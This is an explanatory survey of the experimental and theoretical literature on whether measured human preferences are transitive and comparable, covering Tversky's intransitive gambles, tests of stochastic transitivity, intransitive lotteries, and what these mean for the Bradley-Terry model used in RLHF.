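# Are Measured Human Preferences Transitive and Comparable in Complex Choices?

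## What it means for preferences to be transitive and comparable

A preference is a person's comparison of one option with another, such as wanting this flat more than that one. Economists and psychologists usually study preferences by watching what people choose, and they often interpret the choices as a ranking of the options. AI developers do much the same when they ask people which of two chatbot answers is better and train a model on the replies. A ranking exists only if the comparisons have two properties, transitivity and comparability. Transitivity means that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Comparability, which economists usually call completeness, means that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.

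### Rankings and scores

Definitions of preference usually start with weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that a person considers x at least as good as y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the other relations from it. The person strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them (x ~ y) if both hold. Her preferences are comparable if, for every pair of options, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. If neither holds for some pair, she does not rank the two options at all, which is different from ranking them equally.

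Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and cares about rent, commute and size.

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Commute | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Her rule is to prefer whichever flat is better on two of the three attributes. Flat A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and commute, and C beats A on commute and size. Her preferences now form a cycle, although each comparison looks sensible on its own. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, credits an example of this form to a 1954 paper by May. If she cared about only one attribute, preferring the better flat could never produce a cycle, which is one reason to expect more violations of transitivity as options get more complex. The best-known argument that a cycle is irrational is the money pump. She would pay a little for each swap from B to A, from A to C and from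 C to B, so she could end up with the flat she started with and less money.

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who can't taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she plainly isn't.

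Both properties are needed to represent preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The flat-hunter's cycle would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. Any two numbers can be compared, so a utility function also compares every pair of options, including pairs the person cannot compare. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists both comparability and transitivity as necessary for such a representation. For a finite set of options they are also sufficient, because each option's score can be the number of options it is at least as good as. If transitivity holds but comparability fails, options can still be scored so that x scores higher than y whenever the person prefers x. But a higher score for x does not then show that she prefers it, because the two options may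 be incomparable for her.

### When the same person answers differently

The definitions so far treat preferences as fixed, but people sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that in several experiments, people changed their answer on about 25% of pairs when they saw them a second time. These were close calls between gambles with nearly equal expected value but different risk. The paper also reviews a 2001 study by Hey, in which 53 participants made the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions, and their pay depended on the gambles they picked. On average, they switched on 11% of the choices between the first and second sessions and on 9% between the fourth and fifth. None of them gave identical answers in the first two sessions. Hey did not let participants declare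 indifference, so some of the switching may just be random choice between gambles they liked equally.

With this much variation, a single observed cycle proves very little. A person with a perfectly good ranking who slips now and then will produce some cycles by accident. Researchers therefore restate transitivity in terms of choice probabilities, where P(A,B) is how often a person picks A over B when the same choice comes up repeatedly. There are two common versions:

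- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B,C) ≥ 0.5, then P(A,C) ≥ 0.5.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

Weak transitivity concerns only which option wins more often. Strong transitivity also concerns the margins. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A's lead over C should be at least as large as both A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

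Rieskamp and colleagues give an example that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but not strong. Gamble A offers a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70, so all three are worth about 87 cents on average. People preferred A to B with probability 0.59 and B to C with probability 0.72. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a probability of at least 0.72 for A over C, but the actual figure was 0.51. The original experiment collected ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble to another, which Rieskamp and colleagues converted to choice proportions. They favour an explanation from Mellers and Biagini that involves comparability in a loose psychological sense. B and C have similar odds of winning, so people concentrate on the prizes, and $17.50 looks much better than $9.70. A and C have no such similarity to strengthen the preference for A.

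Failures of the strong version are common. In one experiment with monetary gambles, Coombs and Pruitt found them in 25% of triples of options. Rumelhart and Greeno found them in 46% of triples when they asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. These failures can occur without anyone having cyclic preferences, but they do mean that people's margins of preference often don't fit a single scale.

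### Larger menus

A menu is the set of options a person sees together in one choice, and menus with three or more options raise a further issue. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that the preference or odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. (The name is unfortunately overloaded. Rieskamp and colleagues use it for a property of pairwise choices that is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity.)

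In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made the odds version an axiom: if a person picks x twice as often as y from one menu, she picks x twice as often as y from every menu that contains both. As long as every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom holds exactly when each option x has a positive value v(x) and

P(x from menu M) = v(x) / (sum of v over all options in M).

If A, B and C have values of 6, 3 and 1, for example, a person choosing between A and B picks A about 67% of the time and B about 33%. Adding C changes the shares to 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, but the odds of choosing A over B remain two to one.

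Block and Marschak introduced a weaker condition, regularity, in 1960. It requires that adding an option to a menu never raises another option's share. Luce's formula satisfies regularity, as Caliari and Petri (2025) note in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, because a new option can only increase the denominator. But regularity can hold where Luce's axiom fails. If C is a near copy of B and takes half of B's share and none of A's, the shares of A, B and C become 67%, 17% and 17%. Neither A's nor B's share has risen, but the odds of choosing A over B have changed from 2:1 to 4:1.

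Violations of regularity are harder to explain away than violations of Luce's axiom. In a random utility model, a person forms a new ranking of all the options on each occasion and chooses the highest-ranked one available. Their choices can vary widely over time, but the model still satisfies regularity, because a ranking that puts x first among a set of options also puts x first in any subset that includes x. So if adding an option really raises another option's share of choices, no mixture of fixed rankings can account for it.

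It can be reasonable to choose an option more often when another is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines dessert if the fruit basket holds one last apple, but takes the apple if there is also an orange. Adding the orange raises the apple's share of her choices from zero to 100%, because taking the apple would no longer mean taking the last piece of fruit.

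### The Bradley-Terry model

When the menu has just two options, Luce's formula becomes v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)). Write each value as an exponential, v(x) = e^r(x), and the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score r, and the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their scores. This is a much stronger assumption than transitivity. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Because score differences add, the odds multiply, and A must beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84.5% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least 50% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%. For the three gambles above, Bradley-Terry would combine 0.59 and 0.72 to predict about 0.79 for A over C,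 far above 0.51.

A different formula for turning scores into probabilities would still not fit the choices between gambles. Suppose a model gives each option one score, and x's chance of being chosen over y rises with x's score and falls with y's. In any such model, if A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as likely to be chosen over C as over B, because C scores no higher than B. A is also at least as likely as B to be chosen over C, because A scores at least as high as B. Together these two conditions are strong stochastic transitivity, so no model of this type can fit data that violate it.

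### From pairwise labels to a trained model

The Bradley-Terry model is also the standard way to connect human judgments to AI training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then show annotators a prompt with two answers, record which answer each annotator prefers, and use these labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the labels. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model.

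Developers assume comparability at the labelling stage if annotators have to pick a winner. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober make this point about laboratory experiments in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A forced choice between two options makes every recorded answer look like a strict preference, whatever the person thought. When developers fit the scores, they assume transitivity and the stricter condition that margins add up. They also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an answer's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the alternatives. The final stage carries this independence over to the trained model. In the mathematical ideal, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability in the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This is Luce's formula again, applied to the set of all possible answers.

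### Whose cycle is it?

Raheja and Pochhi state flatly that human preferences contain cycles and that the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail in practice. They may well be right, but a cycle in pairwise data can have quite different causes, as the three orderings in the table of flats show.

One person's preferences can be cyclic. If the flat-hunter who counts attributes applies her rule without error, she will always pick A over B, B over C and C over A, so no ranking describes her preferences at any moment.

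A person's choices can vary between occasions even when each choice follows a transitive ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic whose student offers her two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and who always picks the one closer to where she has been teaching. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ranking was transitive on every occasion. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore argue that such a violation is poor evidence of cyclic preferences, and they test a different condition, the triangle inequality, which every mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy.

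A group's majority choices can be cyclic even when every member's preferences are transitive. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The academic and the three voters produce identical tallies, and a Bradley-Terry model fits both equally badly, because no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The academic's tallies are missing the day of each choice. The voters' tallies are missing who cast each vote, and even with that information, someone has to decide how to weigh one person's ranking against another's. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart using a preference dataset that pools one label per pair from many annotators, without recording who gave which label or asking anyone twice.

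## Tversky's cycles and the dispute over noise

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to find people who choose in a cycle repeatedly, not just by an occasional slip. His *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) lists seven earlier experiments on preferences, none of which found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He thought researchers were unlikely to find one without a theory of where to look, so he designed five gambles for which a plausible rule of thumb produces a cycle.

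### Five gambles

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card, with the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. A 25-cent difference in prizes was obvious, but a difference of one twenty-fourth of a disc was hard to see. Suppose someone treats chances that differ by 2/24 or less as equal and takes the larger prize, but takes the better chance when the difference is bigger. She picks a ($5.00) over c ($4.50), and c over e ($4.00), because the prizes are larger. But the chances for a and e differ by 4/24, so she picks e over a.

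This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. One attribute takes priority, as the first letter does in a dictionary, but differences below a threshold on that attribute don't count. The rule can be sensible. Tversky imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but, knowing that IQ scores are unreliable, treats applicants within three points of each other as equal and hires the more experienced one. He also describes a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and accepts one accessory after another because each adds little to the price. When the total reaches $2,593, the buyer realises he would rather have the basic car.

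Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the larger prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks. They faced all ten pairs four times in each session, so each person made 20 choices on every pair. Tversky mixed in unrelated gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

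Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violation was significant for five of them on his test. One participant explained that he chose by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

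The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave a short version of the task to another 36 undergraduates, using three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 met his criterion for a likely cycle. Only six did when he doubled the gaps between the probabilities, and eight did when he cut the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10.

In a second experiment, students chose between pairs of college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky screened 36 students, selected 15 and built sets of five applicants around each student's apparent threshold. The students' majority choices were cyclic in about 31% of triples, compared with an expected 20% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30% under the lexicographic semiorder. Each student saw each pair only three times, so the individual results are much weaker than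 those for the gambles.

### Comparing options attribute by attribute

A lexicographic semiorder discards information, but Tversky showed that people can also get cycles while using all of it. In his additive difference model, a person compares two options on each attribute separately, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results:

x ≽ y if and only if φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) ≥ 0.

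Here uᵢ(x) is the subjective value of x on attribute i, and φᵢ is an increasing function that converts a difference in that value between options into an advantage or disadvantage. On each attribute, an option gains as much from a difference in its favor as it would lose from an equal difference against it.

In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) give an example using Tversky's gambles. Suppose a person values the advantage of a larger prize at d and the advantage of a better chance of winning at 0.4d², where d is the number of steps between two gambles in the table. For gambles two steps apart, the prize's advantage is larger (2 against 1.6), so she prefers a to c and c to e. For gambles four steps apart, the advantage in probability is larger (6.4 against 4), so she prefers e to a. She considers both prize and probability in every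 comparison, but gives large differences in probability more than proportional weight.

Tversky proved when the model guarantees transitivity, and the condition depends on the number of attributes:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive only if the two φ functions have the same shape, up to a change of units.
- With three or more, they are transitive only if every φ is a straight line.

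If every φ is a straight line, comparing options attribute by attribute gives the same ranking as comparing their total scores. If any φ is curved, someone who compares complex options this way will have cyclic preferences among some set of options. The theorem doesn't establish how often she will encounter such a set. Tversky thought that such methods usually approximate people's true preferences well, and that he had designed his gambles to exploit the exceptions.

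### The adviser and the triangle inequality

Tversky took a person to prefer x to y if she chose x over y more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this makes sense only if her preferences stay fixed. Their example is the academic described earlier, who meets a student she advises at whichever place is closer to her classroom. She chooses A over B in 20 of 30 choices, and B over C and C over A equally often, although she ranks the places by distance every time.

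A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no series of rankings can produce them. A ranks above B on 90% of occasions and B ranks above C on 90%, so both must be true on at least 80% of occasions. On all of those, A also ranks above C, so he should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, any mixture of rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality:

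P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

For the first adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. For the second, it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit.

Regenwetter and colleagues' mixture model of choice is the random utility model applied to pairs, so P(x,y), the probability of choosing x over y, is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The model places no restrictions on how often each ranking occurs. For up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits the model if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, so Tversky's five gambles are a convenient test.

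### How many people violate it?

Tversky also compared his results with a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one of his participants. Regenwetter and colleagues found that many later papers cited the original result and very few mentioned the correction.

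Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the triangle inequality on Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants had choice proportions that violated it, but only participant 3's violation was clearly significant (p = 0.01), while participant 6's was borderline (p = 0.05). Since Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers for their tendency to cycle, they suggest that one significant violation could be a false positive.

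Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, 12 fell outside the limits and four did so significantly, fewer than the five or so that a 5% error rate allows. But pooling can hide a minority of people whose preferences are cyclic. The results for individuals were more mixed. None of five people in a study by Tsai and Böckenholt violated the inequality significantly, but four of 12 gray jays did in a study by Waite, as did four of five people in a 1977 replication by Montgomery. Regenwetter and colleagues give Montgomery's result little weight because he had preselected the five people and showed them each pair only ten times. But even if his other 16 volunteers were all perfectly transitive, four out of 21 would still be well above 5%.

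To avoid these problems, Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. One set contained Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, another had gambles of equal expected value, and a third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Four people violated the inequality on the first set and eight on the second, but only one violation in each set was statistically significant, and both came from the same person. The third set produced no significant violations.

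In simulations with 20 choices per pair, their test detected 76.6% of violations on average. This suggests that it can detect large violations, but the simulated cases were spread across the space of possible choice probabilities, and many would have been far more extreme than Tversky's participants. Participant 1 chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which puts the left side of the inequality at 1.15, over the limit. This person exceeded the limit on five other triples too, yet the test gave p = 0.34.

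### Why counting cycles misleads

Many researchers have measured how intransitive someone is by counting cyclic triples. Regenwetter and colleagues show that this count can be badly misleading. A person might prefer the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, she has one cyclic triple. If it is that she prefers 0 to 101, she has 100, because every number in between completes a cycle. In both cases, changing one answer would give her a perfect ranking.

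Indifference also produces cycles. Five options form ten triples, and if a person flips a coin for every pair, a quarter of the triples will be cyclic on average, or about 50 over 20 rounds. In the experiment with 18 students, the two datasets that significantly violated the triangle inequality had 29 and 46 cyclic triples. Twelve datasets without a significant violation had more than 29, and six of these fitted the mixture model perfectly.

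Some researchers instead look for more cyclic patterns than chance would produce. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) that this standard becomes useless as the number of options grows. Five options allow 1,024 patterns of pairwise choices, of which only 120 are transitive. A person who chose at random would therefore be intransitive about 88% of the time and still pass the test.

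### The replies

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, asked in what way each person is transitive, not just whether they are. They compared four transitive models (the mixture model and weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity) with a model that allows any choice probabilities. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data on average across all the probabilities each allows. This favors a stricter model if the data fall within the range it permits. In their replication, 29 students chose 12 times between the gambles in each of Tversky's pairs, without time pressure. For 19 students, there was strong support for one of the transitive models. For six, there was strong evidence against all four models, and the results for the remaining four students were inconclusive.

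By contrast, Ranyard and colleagues fitted a model that can predict cycles. They simplified Tversky's additive difference model by setting the log-odds of choosing the larger prize to a₀ + a₁d, where d is again the number of steps between the gambles. If the log-odds change sign between one step and four, the person's majority choices form a cycle. Any a₀ other than zero is also incompatible with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds for two single steps add up to the log-odds for a double step.

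For Tversky's participant 1, the best estimates are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. With these values, the model predicts that the participant will choose the larger prize 82% of the time when the gambles are one step apart, 64% at two steps, 40% at three and 20% at four. The actual averages were 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%, which is a good fit for a two-parameter model of ten choice proportions.

Across Tversky's experiment and six replications, Ranyard and colleagues found that a model predicting violations of weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for about a third of participants. In roughly a third of those cases, a transitive model also fitted well. They found such violations for four of the 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues and count that experiment as a successful replication of Tversky. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists the same experiment among the failures to replicate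 him. The disagreement is mostly about which standard of transitivity to use, because nearly all of these students satisfied a different one, the triangle inequality, or came close enough.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, tested both standards with newer methods. They also compared the additive difference model with a threshold model based on the lexicographic semiorder. Their results for Tversky's eight participants depend heavily on the method. The first three columns of figures are p-values, and the last column shows which standards are violated by the best-supported model in the Bayesian comparison.

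| Participant | Weak transitivity, Tversky's test | Weak transitivity, corrected test | Triangle inequality | Standards violated by best-supported model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | < 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | Both |
| 2 | < 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.59 | Weak transitivity |
| 3 | < 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Both |
| 4 | < 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Weak transitivity |
| 5 | < 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Weak transitivity |
| 6 | < 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Both |
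| 7 | < 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 8 | No violation | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |

The corrected test gives three significant violations, compared with five in Tversky's original count and one in the 1985 count.

The 2024 paper covers 116 people in five experiments, but 26 of them were volunteers whom Tversky and Montgomery screened out. The three replications that did not select people for their tendency to cycle are more informative. The best-supported model violated both standards for 19 of their 77 participants, only weak stochastic transitivity for another 12, and only the triangle inequality for one more. So about 40% violated at least one standard, on gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles.

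The strongest evidence that these patterns aren't just noise is that they are predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest, or the same person's choices under other conditions, to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. They predicted violations for 29 people, and the best model showed one for 19 or 20 of them, depending on the analysis. It showed a violation for only four or five of the 31 people for whom they had not predicted one. The method did poorly on the data from Regenwetter and colleagues, where it was right about only two of six people.

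The additive difference model beat Tversky's favoured threshold model for about 20% of all participants, while the threshold model was clearly better for only a handful. The threshold model even fitted badly for the participant who told Tversky that he switched from payoff to probability, because his choice proportions changed gradually with distance. Most people with cyclic majorities seem to have weighed all the differences, including the small ones.

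### What the two standards can show

A violation of weak stochastic transitivity shows cyclic preferences only if the person's preferences stay fixed between trials. Ranyard and colleagues defend this assumption for Tversky's task, where students choose between cards and nothing relevant changes from one trial to the next. The adviser's circumstances, by contrast, change with a new classroom three times a week.

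The gambles also make a mixture of rankings less plausible. A person whose rankings vary can choose a over c, c over e and e over a most of the time only if they sometimes rank c last of the three, although c lies between a and e on both prize and chance. A drifting taste for risk would not normally produce that ranking. If someone always values a gamble as its chance of winning times some positive power of the prize, c never comes last, however much the power varies. The mixture model is too permissive in this respect, because it allows such odd rankings as freely as sensible ones.

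With five options, weak stochastic transitivity allows only about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, and Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the mixture model allows even fewer. The mixture model also rules out the choice probabilities of some people who have no cyclic preferences. Suppose someone always ranks A above B above C, but picks the wrong option by mistake on 10% of A–B trials, 10% of B–C trials and 30% of A–C trials. They will choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, a combination the model doesn't allow.

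The most convincing cases violate both standards on the same three options. Tversky's participant 3 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 80% and e over a 75%. Each figure is above 50%, so the majority choices form a cycle. The figures also add up to 225%, and no mixture of rankings can produce a total above 200%. Random mistakes can't explain the excess if they occur on fewer than half the trials and are equally likely whatever the person's current ranking. Such mistakes pull every proportion towards 50%, so without them the three figures would be even higher. With only 20 choices per pair, some of the excess could be sampling error.

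Passing the triangle inequality, on the other hand, is weak evidence that someone's preferences are transitive. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on a third of occasions, and follow one of the six possible rankings at random on the others. She would then make each of these three choices two-thirds of the time, exactly like the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the data they analysed, but they prefer the mixture of rankings because it is simpler. Choice proportions alone cannot settle the matter, because they do not show which answers the person gave together on the same occasion.

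## Experiments that separate random error from cyclic preference

Besides choice proportions, some later experiments recorded which answers a person gave together and whether she gave the same set again. Others recorded how quickly she chose. Much of this work uses lotteries based on a puzzle in probability.

### Lotteries that beat each other in a circle

Each of these three lotteries has three equally likely prizes, with an average of $5.

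| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 |

When A and B are drawn independently, there are nine equally likely pairs of prizes. A pays more in five of them, because $9 beats all three of B's prizes, while $4 and $2 each beat $1. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, 5/9. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, without making any mistakes. Someone who cares only about the average prize will be indifferent among all three.

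This is the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, which *Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces to a short note from 1959. The probability of winning can exceed 5/9. In Efron's dice, the first die has four 4s and two 0s, the second has only 3s, the third has four 2s and two 6s, and the fourth has three 5s and three 1s. Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and the fourth beats the first with the same probability.

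Choosing the option most likely to pay the most can be sensible. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking the portfolio that earns the most. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B always pays $3 million, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A is likely to beat B, B is likely to beat C, and C is likely to beat A, so a broker who sees only two at a time should choose in a cycle. If she sees all three, she should pick A, which earns the most with probability 4/9.

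The rule ignores how much larger the winning prize is. Butler and Pogrebna describe it as an extreme case of comparing options attribute by attribute, which Tversky showed can produce cyclic preferences.

### Butler and Pogrebna's experiment

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design sets of three lotteries, or triples. In most of them, X offers a good chance of a moderate prize, Y is a sure amount and Z offers a small chance of a large prize. In the triple that produced the most cycles, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3 and Z beats X with probability 5/9.

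A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between the lotteries in every pair and then ranked all three lotteries in each triple. After a break, they did both tasks again. Each student then drew one question at random and played the chosen lottery for cash.

Ten of the eleven triples followed the new design, and on these the students' pairwise choices were cyclic 26.5% of the time. Every student cycled at least once. But this average is weak evidence of cyclic preference by itself, because people who flipped coins would cycle 25% of the time. The academic who meets her student at the nearest place would cycle a third of the time if her schedule changed at random between choices.

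The triple described above is much stronger evidence, because it produced cycles 119 times out of 200 (59.5%). The eleventh triple, a control similar to lotteries from older research, produced them only 6% of the time.

Cycles also tended to recur. Of the 31 students who gave the same three answers in both rounds for the £15, £10 and £27 lotteries, 26 had answers that formed a cycle. Across the ten triples, the 51 most consistent students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other 49. If carelessness were the main cause, the less consistent students should have had more cycles.

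But nearly three-quarters of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the paradox predicts, with students preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. The paradox helped Butler and Pogrebna find lotteries that produce cycles, but it doesn't explain most of those cycles. Regret might explain them, because it would make people give extra weight to large differences between the prize they win and the prize they could have won.

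The students' rankings of all three lotteries often contradicted their pairwise choices. With the same triple, they chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 pairwise choices, but in 97 of those cases they ranked Y above Z when X was also on the menu. Y came first in 48.5% of rankings but was chosen over Z in only 35.5% of pairwise choices. This violates regularity, which requires that adding an option never make an existing one more likely to be chosen, so no mixture of preference orders can produce it. Random errors are also a poor explanation, because without them the pairwise figure would be even further below 50%.

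Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people focus on the £27 prize when they compare Z with Y, and that adding X draws their attention to the probabilities, which would be a context effect. Across the ten triples, students who chose Z over Y kept that order in only 47% of their rankings. By comparison, students gave the same answer 68% of the time when they repeated pairwise choices.

### Estimating the error rate

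These comparisons suggest that some cycles are real, but they don't show how many. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues developed true-and-error models to estimate this. The models assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session, so if she answers the same question in two different ways, one of the answers must be an error. The method has five steps:

1. Ask each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between.
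2. Estimate the error rate for each question. If the chance of an error is e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In an example from Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, 20% of people change their answer, which gives e ≈ 0.113.
3. Correct the choice proportions. If 75% of answers favor A and a share p of people truly prefer A, then 0.75 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so p is about 0.82.
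4. Do this for all three pairs in a triple together. There are eight possible patterns of true preference, of which two are cyclic, and 64 possible combinations of answers across the two repetitions. Find the shares of the eight patterns and the three error rates that best fit the data.
5. Fit the model again with both cyclic shares set to zero. If the fit is significantly worse, reject transitivity.

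Repeating the questions helps separate random error from cyclic preference because the same accidental cycle rarely occurs twice. Suppose everyone ranks Y first, X second and Z third, and answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. About 8% of people will choose Z over Y by mistake while getting the other two questions right, which produces a cycle. Only about 0.7% will do this both times.

The method depends on errors being independent. If someone misreads a lottery the same way throughout a session, the model's estimate of their true preference will include the misreading. Birnbaum uses "true" only for whatever systematically drives choices in a particular experiment, and accepts that a different experiment might produce different preferences.

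### The same lotteries, tested again

Birnbaum first applied the model to Butler and Pogrebna's data. Across all eleven triples, he estimated that 18% of true preference patterns were cyclic, and he found significant violations of transitivity in four triples. In the four triples with the most cycles, his estimate was 44%, higher than the 36% of raw answers that were cyclic, because errors can hide cycles as well as create them. Selecting the triples with the highest rates favors those whose rates were high by chance, so we should expect a new experiment to find fewer cycles.

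In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) used these four triples in an experiment with 22 students, who answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions, all within about two hours. The colour of a single marble determined the prize for both lotteries, so students could easily see which lottery paid more for each colour. He estimated that 14% of true preference patterns were cyclic. Seven students had significant cycles on at least one triple, at least part of the time.

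These seven students differed considerably. One followed the cycle predicted by the paradox about 95% of the time. Another followed it almost perfectly on two triples, but consistently ranked Z first, X second and Y third on the other two. A third gave mostly transitive answers at first and only cyclic ones in the last eight sessions. This student's overall choice proportions satisfied the triangle inequality on all four triples, because those proportions averaged the cyclic sessions with the earlier ones.

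Birnbaum also found that students' preferences drifted. They changed 13.5% of their answers within a session but 18.1% between sessions, and for most of them the gap between two sessions predicted how much their answers changed. Regenwetter and colleagues' test of the triangle inequality assumed that each choice is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of rankings, and this drift is evidence against that assumption.

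In Birnbaum's 2023 experiment, 220 students answered each question four times, twice in each of two blocks. He analysed another 40 students separately because their answers were inconsistent. About 9% of the main group's sets of answers were cyclic, but he estimated that only 3% of their true preference patterns were. The estimate stayed at 3% when he let the error rate depend on which option a person truly preferred. This estimate was statistically significant, but Birnbaum considers the effect too small to base a general theory of decision making on.

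The earlier experiment's small sample and much greater length may partly explain why the estimate fell from 14% to 3% on the same lotteries. That experiment had only 22 people, so the student who cycled 95% of the time accounts for about four of the 14 percentage points. Several students also developed cycles only after many sessions. But length can't explain the high rate in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, which was about as short as the 2023 one. Their students came from a different population and saw lotteries with independent prizes. Birnbaum had expected shared marble draws to make cycles more common, because they make the most probable winner easier to spot.

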